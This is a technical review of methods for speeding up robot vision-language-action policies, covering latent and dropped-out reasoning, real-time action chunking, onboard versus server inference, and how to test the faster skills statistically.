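Suppose the camera is 80 cm above the table, and its line of sight to a cup's rim drops 0.8 cm and runs 0.6 cm forward for every centimetre travelled. If the rim is 8 cm high, the line must drop 72 cm to reach it, so the line is 90 cm long and the rim is 54 cm in front of the camera. This calculation takes only a few lines of text. When RoMA-27B closed the gripper on an object in one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, the gripper's centre was typically 0.7 cm from the object's centre.

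Two changes outside the reasoning also save time. The model can request up to four actions per reply, which halved the number of calls in its successful episodes. It also keeps short notes from turn to turn instead of the whole history, so its prompt averages 3,800 tokens, about a ninth of PEAR-27B's.

PEAR-27B, which trained on LIBERO tasks, succeeds more often than RoMA-27B on LIBERO-PRO, at 65.9%. But its average episode takes 584 seconds and RoMA-27B's takes 134, so PEAR-27B succeeds about 4 times an hour and RoMA-27B about 15. RoMA-27B also adapts better to a new set-up, because its prompt includes the camera's position as numbers. On the RoboLab benchmark, which neither model had trained on, RoMA-27B reached 39.3% and PEAR-27B 22.1%. RoMA-27B also succeeded in 23 of 30 trials on a real arm, without any real-robot training data.

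Training a model to reason briefly seems to work much better than telling it to, since PEAR-27B lost most of its success on LIBERO at its low reasoning setting. But even a delay of 4.75 seconds works only when the scene stays still.

### Replacing words with vectors

ThinkAct, a VLA from 2025, writes about 250 tokens of reasoning before it acts. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaced that text with six latent vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network. The model produces them one after another, as it would produce words, but never turns them into words.

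The difficulty is that nobody knows what the right vectors are, so there is nothing to copy directly. The researchers got around this with a teacher that writes text and a second small model that translates between vectors and text:

1. The teacher, a model with 3 billion parameters, learns by reinforcement learning to write reasoning that leads to good answers and good predictions of the gripper's path. It writes five texts for each prompt, and the system keeps the best and the worst.
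2. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but produces six vectors instead of text.
3. The verbalizer, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, learns to turn the student's vectors into the teacher's good texts.
4. The verbalizer's weights are then fixed. Training continues to adjust the student, so that its vectors make the good text more likely and the bad text less likely.
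5. At the same time, training pulls the student's internal state, at the point where it commits to a path, towards the teacher's state at that point.
6. A separate action model learns to turn the student's planned path into arm movements.

The loss in step 4 is

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (G − B))

Here G is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good text becomes when the verbalizer is given the vectors, B is the same for the bad text, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Step 5, the trajectory alignment, uses the squared distance between the two internal states. This step is needed because a text can describe a sensible plan without saying exactly where the gripper should go. The student also predicts five points along the gripper's path at once, while the teacher needs 60 to 70 tokens to write them out. The robot doesn't need the verbalizer at run time.

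| Model | Time per decision | LIBERO | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkAct, 7 billion parameters | 7.5 s | 84.4% | 68.3% |
| MolmoAct, 7 billion | 6.7 s | 86.8% | 64.9% |
| ThinkAct, 3 billion | 5.7 s | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Fast-ThinkAct, 3 billion | 0.8 s | 89.7% | 68.7% |

On questions about robot scenes, the student with six vectors scored 53.3, higher than the teacher with its full text (49.8) or with no text (46.5). Simpler ways to shorten the teacher's text also scored lower than the student. The teacher scored 46.3 when its text was cut off at six tokens, and 47.8 after training that penalised length and reduced the text to about 50 tokens. The student did worse with 1, 30 or 100 vectors than with six.

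The gains in robot control were smaller. Across three simulated benchmarks, Fast-ThinkAct averaged 68.2%, its text-writing teacher 67.2%, and a model with only the initial supervised training 64.7%. All the training on reasoning therefore added 3.5 percentage points. A better ordinary policy can make a larger difference. OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts actions directly, scores 97.1% on the same LIBERO tasks.

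*LaST0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors that don't stand for words. A slow part of the network predicts the camera image, the three-dimensional shape of the scene and the arm's own state at four moments in the near future. It produces one vector for each at each moment, 12 in total, and training compares them with what happened next in the recording. A fast part reads the stored vectors and the current image and produces the motion.

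The slow part runs once for every four steps of the fast part. As with HiRT, training exposes the fast part to vectors of varying age so that it learns to use old ones. This raised success on ten simulated tasks to 82%, compared with 75% to 79% for versions trained at one fixed ratio, from one-to-one to one-to-four.

LaST0 ran at 15.4 Hz on an RTX 4090 graphics card. CoT-VLA, which generates a picture of the next goal before acting, ran at 1.1 Hz and succeeded in 66% of attempts. On six real tasks with Franka arms, LaST0 succeeded in 72% of attempts, π0.5 in 59% and CoT-VLA in 50%. When the robot had to put an egg on bread three times in a row while the objects moved, LaST0 finished all three in 33% of attempts and π0.5 in 7%.

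### Using the text only in training

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained policies on reasoning text in several ways and ran most of them without it. With reasoning dropout, the policy learns to write its reasoning before acting, but a random share of the training examples omit the reasoning, so it also learns to act without it. With pre-training, the model first learns only to write the reasoning, then only to act. With co-training, it learns both at once from separate examples. With scaffolding, the policy sees the reasoning as input but doesn't have to write it. A last version replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler tokens to test whether extra computing time alone helps.

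| Training | Text at run time | LIBERO-90, simulated | Bridge tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | none | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Filler tokens | filler | 63–64% | – |
| Co-training | none | 69.3% | – |
| Scaffolding | none | 70.3% | – |
| Pre-training | none | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning dropout | none | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full reasoning | at every step | 76.6% | 77.5% |

Full reasoning ran at 1 to 1.2 Hz on an H100, even with optimised software, while the versions that generated no text ran at 3.5 Hz or more. Pre-training has the practical advantage that the reasoning texts and the robot motions can come from different recordings. The researchers suspect that co-training did worse because the network learned to write and to act with largely separate sets of weights, so neither skill helped the other.

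Latent Semantic Scaffolding, described by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, never asks the policy to write anything. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of a person adjusting a bottle, and Gemini 3 Flash divided each one into phases, such as gripping and rotating, and explained the physical reason for each phase. A text encoder turned every explanation into a vector e. While the policy learned to predict the person's movements, an extra term in the loss pulled its internal vectors towards these explanations:

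total loss = action loss + 0.1 × average of (1 − cos(g(h), e))

Here h is the policy's internal vector for a short stretch of movement, e is the vector for the explanation of the phase containing that stretch, and g is a small network that converts one kind of vector into the other. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. After this stage, the researchers discarded g and the text encoder and trained the policy on 50 robot demonstrations of each task. The finished policy runs exactly as fast as one trained without explanations.

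| Training before the robot demonstrations | Adjust bottle | Shake bottle | Can and pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard human recordings | 70% | 34% | 9.1% |
| Plus the 500 bottle recordings, no explanations | 79% | 45% | 20% |
| Plus one explanation vector per recording | 85% | 39% | 19% |
| Plus one explanation vector per phase | 90% | 54% | 26% |

The 500 recordings show the first task, which is related to shaking a bottle but quite different from the task with the can and the pot. The explanations helped on the first task, and matching them phase by phase also seems to have helped on the other two. But with 100 attempts per figure, chance alone could explain either of those two gains over the recordings without explanations. The content of the text clearly mattered, since success on the bottle task fell to 58% when the researchers replaced the explanations with the plain instruction. The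 policy reached 71% when it was given the explanations as input and 74% when it had to predict their words, both below the 79% it reached without explanations.

### Driving

Driving models face the same problem with much less time to spare. SimLingo, a driving VLA that also comments on what it is doing, takes 1.54 seconds per camera frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. In *RT-VLA*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller student to match SimLingo's internal features, planned path and comments. In driving mode the student takes 34 milliseconds, during which the same car travels half a metre. It scored 85.19 on a simulated driving benchmark, compared with 85.07 for SimLingo. The same student trained without SimLingo's guidance scored 34.05.

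However, an earlier version of SimLingo without language scored 85.94 at 41 milliseconds per frame. RT-VLA therefore shows that a small model can learn to drive from a large one, but not whether it keeps the benefits of reasoning, because reasoning gave no benefit on this benchmark.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model that still writes out its reasoning, but only when the situation requires it. The model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from image to planned path on a computer inside the car. A separate model, AlpaJudge, scores the quality of the reasoning, and developers can use the scores to choose training examples or as rewards. Like the event triggers in X-Harness, this design saves the most computation on routine stretches, but it depends on the model detecting when conditions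 are no longer routine.

### What the text contributes at run time

Written reasoning may help a policy because having to write where the objects are trains it to detect them, and this ability stays in its weights after the writing stops. It may also help because writing lets the policy work out something it can't compute in one pass. Only a policy that benefits in the second way should get worse when it stops writing.

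Several results suggest that written reasoning helps mostly by improving the policy's weights during training. On LIBERO-90, the policy trained with reasoning dropout did as well without text as the full reasoning policy did with it. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a similar test on DeepThinkVLA, a VLA that reasons in text. Replacing its chain of thought with an empty one lowered its success rate on LIBERO only from 93.0% to 92.7%. The filler tokens in Chen and colleagues' experiment lowered success, so extra computing steps don't help on their own.

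On the real Bridge tasks the text did matter, as full reasoning beat reasoning dropout by 17 percentage points, too much to be chance with 111 trials each. Its 8-point lead over pre-training could be chance. The differences were largest on unusual requests: when the robot had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, full reasoning succeeded in 67% of attempts, reasoning dropout in 22% and pre-training in none. Without the text, the dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or bump into obstacles.

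Chen and colleagues think the two benchmarks differ because LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, so the text for each task hardly varies and the network can memorise it. RoMA-27B probably needs its text for a similar reason, since the position of a cup's rim changes with every scene and has to be calculated each time, unlike the plan "reach, grasp, lift, place", which stays the same and which the network can store in its weights. LaST0's success rate fell from 82% to 68% without the vectors, but that version presumably never learned to predict the future either, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit came from learning to predict or from using the vectors.

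An engineer can find out which case applies by training the policy with reasoning dropout, so that it can run with or without the written reasoning, and comparing both settings on the robot's own tasks. The test needs as much variety as the robot will meet in use, because a narrow test will make the reasoning look unnecessary.

### What people lose when they can't read it

Readable text helps people find out why a robot failed. When the policy in Zawalski and colleagues' experiments failed to pick up a screwdriver, its text showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. People could also correct the policy through the text. On the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit, and the policy followed the new text for five steps. These corrections raised success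 by 48 percentage points. The same kind of remark helped OpenVLA and RT-2-X, a larger VLA, much less.

Software can use the text in the same way while the robot runs. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, word by word, whether a VLA's reasoning would turn out correct, and to steer it towards better wording when it looked wrong. On Alpamayo 1.5, a larger driving model from NVIDIA, the method raised correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and cut collisions by 30.4% on a set of difficult drives. They chose those drives because the uncorrected model had done badly on them, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement, but the method also beat picking the best of four texts on the same drives.

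The corrections raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but it completed about as many tasks as before. In one example, the text wrongly stated that the robot had grasped a packet of cream cheese, and correcting it hardly changed the next movement. This fits the result with the empty chain of thought. The text had little influence on what the robot did, so people would lose only a misleading explanation if it were removed.

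Training can also loosen the link between text and action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo models on 200 driving scenes, before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often planned a better path even where an annotator found its reasoning no better or worse. The researchers then trained a driving model with a reward for reasoning that matched the scene, stayed consistent from step to step and led to the chosen action. On images edited to contain rare hazards, this model responded to the change 1.6 times as often as a leading policy.

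The faster designs give weaker explanations. Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer can turn the six vectors back into sentences, but Huang and colleagues note that it sometimes produces plausible but wrong descriptions. In RT-VLA, a separate language branch explains recorded moments after the drive. That branch was trained after the driving part was finished and fixed, so its comments can describe the scene but can't have influenced the steering.

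Before removing the written reasoning, an engineer can swap in a different sentence and see whether the robot moves differently. If it does, people can use the text to check and correct the robot. They won't be able to do this with the faster policy, so it will need other safeguards, such as limits on force and checks on the result. Keeping the slower version to replay recorded failures takes little effort and may help to diagnose them, although its text explains only what the slower version would have done.

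## Running the fast policy without pauses

A trained policy can still leave the robot waiting. The π0.5 policy that Kim and colleagues trained partly on GPT-6 Astra's demonstrations sent fewer than 20 commands a second to an arm meant to receive 30. π0.5 has about 4 billion parameters, and one call to it can take from 23 milliseconds on a data-centre chip to 405 on a computer that fits inside a robot. Engineers can keep the arm moving during much of this time by computing the next movement while it carries out the current one. They can also shorten the call, or run the model on a faster computer elsewhere.

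### How much of a chunk is out of date

π0.5 can predict 50 actions in one call, which last one second at 50 Hz. If the call takes 100 milliseconds, the moments for the first five actions have already passed when the chunk arrives:

actions out of date = call time ÷ time per action = 100 ms ÷ 20 ms = 5

In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out perhaps 25 actions, then holds still while the policy computes the next ones. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured 76 milliseconds per call for π0.5 on an RTX 4090, plus 10 to 20 for the local network. The arm therefore waits about 90 milliseconds after every 500 milliseconds of motion, or 15% of the time. If a distant server added 200 milliseconds, the arm would wait 37% of the time. The stops also change how the arm moves, so the policy has to act in conditions that its training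 data didn't contain.

Stopping also slows the robot's reactions. In the worst case, a cup moves just after the camera has taken a picture. The robot has to finish the call based on that picture, carry out the resulting actions and make another call before it responds. If it computes while it moves, it can skip the middle part:

slowest reaction when stopping = time spent moving + 2 × call time

slowest reaction when computing on the move = 2 × call time

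*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) timed π0.5 with one camera image at 32 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. With half a second of movement between calls, the slowest reaction takes 565 milliseconds if the robot stops during each call and 65 milliseconds if it keeps moving. Most of the difference comes from the half-second of movement, so a robot that stopped after five actions would also react much sooner, but it would pause five times as often.

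### Why naive overlap makes the arm jerk

Suppose the gripper has to pass a box, and the current chunk takes it round the left side. Partway through, the robot starts a new call, and the policy picks the right side, which was an equally good choice when the camera took the picture. When the new chunk arrives, its next position is 4 cm from the previous one. At 50 Hz the arm has 20 milliseconds to get there, so it would have to move at 2 metres per second. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes this as switching between two valid continuations.

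Averaging the two chunks reduces the jump but steers the gripper towards the box. Black and colleagues tried two forms of averaging on real robot arms. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, both made the arms shake badly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

The arm can jerk even when both chunks go the same way, because the policy plans from where the arm was when the call started. If the gripper is moving down at 20 cm per second, it drops 2 cm during a 100-millisecond call. If the robot then plays the new chunk from the beginning, absolute positions make the gripper jump back up 2 cm, while relative movements leave it 2 cm too low. The robot can skip the first five actions, but that works only if the arm moved during the call as the policy predicted.

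### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It borrows from image editing, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture so that it fits the rest. The method works with any policy that uses flow matching or diffusion and needs no retraining. With π0.5 it runs as follows:

1. The arm carries out at least 25 actions of the current chunk. The system then takes the latest images and starts a call in the background while the arm keeps moving.
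2. The system estimates how many actions the arm will carry out before the call ends, using the longest of the last ten delays. Suppose the answer is six.
3. The next six actions of the old chunk will happen whatever the policy decides, so the system freezes them as the start of the new chunk.
4. The policy turns random noise into a new chunk in five steps. At each step, the system estimates the finished chunk, compares it with what remains of the old one, and pushes the result towards agreement.
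5. When the call ends, the arm skips the six frozen actions, which it has already carried out, and continues from the seventh.

The push in step 4 weakens for actions further ahead. In this example 25 actions of the old chunk remain when the call starts. The six frozen ones have a weight of 1. For the 19 after them, the weight is

weight = c × (e^c − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

where c falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.05. The seventh action gets a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.19 and the twenty-fifth almost nothing, and the last 25 actions of the new chunk are free. The gradual decline matters because when the researchers pushed only on the frozen actions, the new chunk could still change direction right after them, especially when the delay was short. They also had to cap the strength of the push, since a strong one made the chunks diverge.

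Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six two-arm tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, with 480 episodes across all methods and delays. With real-time chunking, the robot did as much work per minute with 200 milliseconds of added delay as with none, while the robot slowed in proportion to the delay when it had to pause. Real-time chunking also made progress faster even with the pauses subtracted, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. Its advantage in the final score was large on the candle task, the only one that allowed no second attempt. Each combination of task, method and delay had only 10 trials, so the totals are more reliable than the results for single tasks.

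Real-time chunking can handle a delay of at most half a chunk, or half a second in this case. The old chunk must last until the new one arrives, and the next call can't begin until the previous one has ended. The method can therefore prevent pauses during a VLA's call, but not during ten seconds of reasoning by a slow model.

Computing the push also lengthened π0.5's calls from 76 to 97 milliseconds, because it needs an extra backward pass through the network at every step.

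### Teaching the policy to expect the delay

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removed that extra work by simulating the delay in training. For each example, the system picks a random delay d from 0 to 10 actions. The policy receives the first d recorded actions without noise and the rest mixed with noise, as in ordinary flow matching. It also receives each action's noise level, which is 0 for the first d, so it can tell which actions are already fixed. Only the remaining actions count toward the loss. On the robot, the next d actions of the old chunk replace the recorded ones, and the policy generates the rest in an ordinary call.

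On a remote H100, the new version's calls took 108 milliseconds end to end, compared with 135 for the original method. In a simulator of fast tasks such as throwing and catching, the new version did better when the delay was two steps or more, and very slightly worse at shorter delays. On two real tasks, building a cardboard box and making espresso, both versions were faster than running the policy with pauses. They were about equally successful and fast, so the new version's benefit on real robots so far is the shorter call.

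The training-time version works only for delays that the engineer has included in training, here up to 200 milliseconds at 50 Hz. It also either freezes each action completely or leaves it free, without the gradual weights of the original. An engineer who is already training a student on a slow model's runs can add it with only a few more lines of code. The original suits a policy that the engineer can't retrain.

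### Planning from where the arm will be

As *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out, neither version explicitly corrects for how far the arm moves during the call. VLASH does. When a call starts, the robot already knows which actions it will carry out before the call ends, so it can work out where it will be. If the arm is at s₁ and two relative movements a₁ and a₂ remain, then

position when the new chunk starts = s₁ + a₁ + a₂

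The policy receives this future position together with the current image, and plans from there.

Tang and colleagues found that ordinary VLAs make little use of the position they receive, so giving them a future position doesn't help much. They therefore trained on examples that pair the image from one moment with the arm's position and target actions from a few steps later. With different shifts, the same image goes with different target actions, and only the position distinguishes them. The shift probably also teaches the policy to anticipate, since by then the demonstrator was responding to events after the image. Processing each image once for several shifts cut the time per training step from 421 to 129 milliseconds.

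On the standard LIBERO tasks, π0.5 with VLASH succeeded in 97.2%, 97.1% and 94.6% of attempts at delays of one, two and three steps, compared with 96.8% with no delay. Little moves in those tasks, so Tang and colleagues also had the robot return a person's ping-pong serves and hit the targets of a whack-a-mole game. The policy ran on a laptop with an RTX 5090.

| Method | Serves returned, out of 20 | Average whack-a-mole score |
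|---|---|---|
| Stop and compute | 0 | 3.2 |
| Naive overlap | 0 | 8.6 |
| Real-time chunking | 0 | 11.0 |
| VLASH | 11 | 28.8 |

The comparison used the original real-time chunking, which took about 50 milliseconds per call on that type of chip, while VLASH took 29. The training-time version does not add this extra delay and might have come closer to VLASH.

Once the pauses are gone, the speed of movement limits the robot. Tang and colleagues sped it up by merging neighbouring actions, so that the arm makes two small movements in the time of one. With VLASH, the robot picked up and sorted cubes at double speed and succeeded at least as often as when it moved at normal speed and stopped to compute. Stacking cubes, which needs more precision, could be sped up only to 1.5 times normal speed. In the ping-pong and whack-a-mole tests, every method ran at double speed.

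### Where the time goes on a robot's computer

A model call that takes 30 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card can take ten times as long on the robot. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLAs on two small computers, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor and a machine with an AMD Ryzen chip. One of the models can generate actions in two ways, so there were 19 configurations. The paper divides each call into seven stages: preparing the input, copying it to the graphics chip, processing the images, reading the prompt, generating the actions, converting the output, and the remaining time.

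On the Jetson, calls took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation. What mattered more was how many times the model had to run part of its network, one run after another, to produce its actions:

time to generate actions = number of repetitions × time per repetition

| Model | How it generates actions | Parameters | Time per call | Time per action |
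|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | flow matching | 3.1 billion | 119 ms | 7 ms |
| π0.5 | flow matching | 4.1 billion | 405 ms | 8 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | all at once | 7.7 billion | 250 ms | 31 ms |
| DeepThinkVLA | written reasoning, then actions | 2.9 billion | 2,396 ms | 240 ms |
| VLA-0 | one token at a time | 3.8 billion | 6,293 ms | 787 ms |

VLA-0 writes its actions as 208 tokens of decimal numbers, and each token takes about 30 milliseconds. OpenVLA-OFT has twice as many parameters but produces all its actions in a single pass, so each call takes 1/25 as long. MolmoAct2 took 553 milliseconds to generate actions with flow matching and 1,275 milliseconds to write them as tokens, using the same weights.

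The last column of the table shows whether the arm runs out of actions. LIBERO's controller uses one every 50 milliseconds, and 10 of the 19 configurations could keep up with it. But the time per action doesn't show how old the images the actions are based on are. π0.5 takes less time per action than VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, because it predicts 50 actions per call instead of 8. VLA-Adapter can respond to a change more than four times as fast, though, because its calls take 93 milliseconds. At 50 Hz, π0.5 on the unoptimised Jetson would have 20 out-of-date actions in each chunk, close to the 25 that real-time chunking can cover.

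Models that write a varying number of tokens take a varying amount of time per call. For the four configurations of this kind, the time per call varied by 12% to 122% over 24 frames of one episode. Real-time chunking has to allow for the longest recent delay, so such a model makes the robot freeze more actions than it usually needs to.

Generating actions was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations. Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026), in *Characterizing VLA Models*, found that action generation took up to 75% of the time for MolmoAct on Jetson computers. On a desktop RTX 4090, however, *VLA-ATTC* (2026) reports that it takes only 27 of 86 milliseconds for π0. An engineer therefore has to time the stages on the robot's own computer before deciding what to speed up.

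Better software helped a great deal. Xu and colleagues made π0.5 seven times faster on the Jetson in three steps:

| Step | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 318 ms | 119 ms |
| Compiled into fewer, larger operations | 128 ms | 117 ms |
| Moved to FlashRT, a program built for fast VLA calls | 73 ms | 81 ms |
| Weights compressed to about 4 bits | 44 ms | 46 ms |

The π0.5 figures start below 405 milliseconds mainly because these runs left out an empty image slot that the standard version processes. The runs also predicted 10 actions per call instead of 50. At 44 milliseconds per call, only two actions in a 50 Hz chunk would be out of date when the chunk arrived. However, the last two steps were available only for these two models on the Jetson.

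The faster software did not speed up input preparation on the CPU, so that step grew from 12% of the time for a GR00T N1.7 call to 39%. Repeatedly waking idle CPU threads took a third of the preparation time, and setting the software to use a single thread avoids this.

Some of these changes alter what the robot does. Two compiled copies of π0.5 sometimes gave opposite gripper commands for the same image, and the 4-bit weights changed π0.5's actions noticeably on at least one of 11 test frames. Xu and colleagues compared the commands but did not measure how often the faster versions completed tasks, so an engineer should repeat the success tests after each change.

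Removing written reasoning saved the most time. Without it, a DeepThinkVLA call took 142 milliseconds instead of 2,396. Leaving the chain of thought empty had hardly changed that model's success rate on LIBERO, but policies that depend on their reasoning text would see a larger drop.

### Skipping part of the calculation

BLURR and ElegantVLA reduce the computation in each call without changing the policy's weights. *BLURR* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started from a version of π0 that took 162 milliseconds per call on an H100 and applied one change after another. Using less precise numbers cut the time to 88 milliseconds, and compiling the model cut it to 57. Reducing the flow-matching steps from ten to four brought it to 35. Storing the processed instruction, which stays the same for the whole episode, and using a faster attention routine brought it to 27. With a single flow-matching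 step, the call took 17 milliseconds.

With BLURR, the average success rate over four simulated tasks was 71%, compared with 70% before. On stacking blocks it fell from 53% to 46%, which could be chance with 100 episodes each. BLURR hasn't been tested on a real robot.

Using a single step has a risk that may not show up in these tasks. The policy starts from pure noise, which contains no information about which path to take, so its best prediction is the average of all the recorded paths. Later steps move from that average towards one of them. A policy that stops after one step can therefore steer into an obstacle, just as one trained on the squared error can. Most of BLURR's saving came from lower precision and compiling, and the engineer can keep both while using four steps.

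*ElegantVLA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reuses results from earlier steps. The VLA can skip some of its work while the arm carries an object through open space, because consecutive images look similar. A small added network selects how much to recompute at each step. The VLA can run the whole image and language part, refresh only the image processing and the first and last language layers, or reuse the previous result for one to three steps. The network separately selects how many flow-matching steps to repeat. Its inputs are the speed of the arm and gripper, how far the episode has progressed, and how much the output of the first language layer has changed since the last full calculation. Li and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning to balance success against computation.

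On six real tasks with the VLA GR00T, the method cut computation by a factor of 2.18 and raised the control rate from 13.8 to 26.3 Hz. The success rate rose from 61.67% to 65.00%, with visible improvement in picking up food from a conveyor belt. The design resembles Fast-VLA, which runs its large model once per episode, but it can process new images when the scene changes. It doesn't process them while reusing an old result, so at 26 Hz it could take about a tenth of a second to detect a sudden change.

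### On the robot or on a server

The model can also run on a bigger computer that the robot reaches over a network. Microsoft Research's *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (2026) argues that this can improve task success and efficiency and support more demanding models. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that model calls were up to three times faster on a nearby server over WiFi 7 than on a Jetson Thor inside the robot. It also cites earlier work in which running the model onboard shortened battery life by up to about 45%.

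The server's speed advantage depends on how well the onboard model is optimised. Xu and colleagues' fastest version of π0.5 takes 44 milliseconds on the Jetson. On an H100, π0.5 with one camera image takes 23 milliseconds, but a busy WiFi network can add tens of milliseconds, so an optimised onboard model could be about as quick. For a VLA without an optimised version, the server is likely to be much faster.

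Network delay also affects how well the robot works. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), π0.5 succeeded 80% of the time on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, over an ideal connection. Adding a delay that varied widely and averaged 10 milliseconds each way reduced this to 70%. A faster graphics chip can make up for such a loss, but it may not if it is far away. In VLALagBench, an RTX 4090 over local WiFi beat an H100 over a slow cloud link.

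If the connection fails altogether, the robot can move only until its last chunk of actions runs out. With 25 actions left at 50 Hz, a dropout of more than half a second stops the arm. That matters little for an arm fixed to a bench, which can stop and resume later, and which an engineer can connect by cable. A home robot that drives from room to room may lose its signal while carrying a hot drink. Xu and colleagues give unreliable wireless connections and the privacy of camera images as reasons to keep the model onboard. A walking robot needs its balance policy onboard even with a reliable connection, because it has only about 12 milliseconds for each command.

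A server makes most sense for a group of robots that stay within reach of it, because they can share one expensive chip and save their batteries. Onboard computing suits robots that travel, work outdoors or enter people's homes, if the policy is small or optimised enough to run on their hardware.

Some systems split the work between a remote server and hardware on or near the robot. In *VLA-ULAP* (2026), the robot occasionally calls a VLA on a server and uses a tiny onboard model to predict the actions in between. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) presents CE-VLA, which keeps image processing and action generation near the robot and runs only its 7-billion-parameter language part remotely. In a small test with 10 trials per condition, a real arm had to put a toy bear into a box. In the harder version,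 the researchers moved the target while the arm was reaching.

| Added network delay | VLASH, target still | VLASH, target moved | CE-VLA, target still | CE-VLA, target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 400 ms | 60% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% | 0% | 80% | 70% |

VLASH can predict where the robot's arm will be after a second, but not where the target will be if someone moves it. CE-VLA's local part keeps receiving new images during the delay, so it can correct the movement even when the remote part's output is out of date.

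## Testing the fast skill and sending failures back

A fast skill that runs without pauses may still fail more often than the slow model it replaced. Engineers need to test for this before relying on the skill, and they need a way to fix the failures they find. They can also use the test results to judge whether the replacement was worth the effort.

### A fair test against the slow model

The test layouts must be new, because programs and policies usually do better on layouts that were used to develop them or to choose between versions. ReSkill therefore keeps a final set that its coding agent never sees. The clock should keep running during model calls. The skill should run exactly as it will in use, because changing the control rate or the history of observations changes the system under test, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

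The slow model then attempts the same layouts with the same time limit. Benchmarks don't always allow this comparison. Qin and colleagues point out that Mind2Act World tests each trained policy on 50 layouts, but tests each language model on only five of them and gives it four times as much simulated time per attempt. The benchmark lists the two groups on separate leaderboards. The time limit can also change the result. On EBench's shop task, GPT-6 Astra didn't finish any episodes within 3,000 steps, with or without a trained policy. By step 5,000, Astra with the trained policy π0.5 had finished three of 20.

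Something other than the model has to decide what counts as a success. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark in which models submit a task when they think it is complete, only 27% of Astra's submissions were correct.

Success rates also need to be considered alongside the time each attempt takes. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, the trained policy and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded equally often, but based on their times per attempt, the policy would succeed roughly 16 times an hour and Opus 5.5 roughly once.

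Running both systems on the same layouts also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose each attempts 50 layouts, and the slow model succeeds on 44 and the fast skill on 38. Both succeed on 36 and both fail on 4, so those 40 layouts can't be used to tell which is better. Of the other ten, only the slow model succeeds on eight and only the fast skill succeeds on two. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed on any of those ten, and a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in nine. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends for matched trials. The result here is inconclusive, so the engineer needs to test more layouts.

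### How many trials are enough

A success rate from a few dozen trials is only a rough estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time:

range = (p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the share of trials that succeeded, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. The frozen programs in *ACE-CaP-0* succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%), for which the formula gives a range of 88.0% to 94.9%.

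Those trials cover eight tasks, with only 30 trials per task. The bread-packing program succeeded in 25 of 30, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 66% to 93%. Ten trials, a common number on real robots, give wider ranges. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the range for each possible result, such as 24% to 76% for five successes and 72% to 100% for ten.

When nothing fails, a shorter rule works. If a skill fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

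highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The charger program in *ACE-CaP-0* succeeded in all 30 trials, but it could still fail up to about one time in ten. Supporting a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time would require 300 trials without a failure. At 1.65 minutes each, these would take more than eight hours, not counting the time to reset the scene.

Comparing two systems takes more trials than measuring one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that about 100 real trials are enough to measure a single success rate to within ten percentage points. Distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 unpaired trials of each, according to *Physical AI*.

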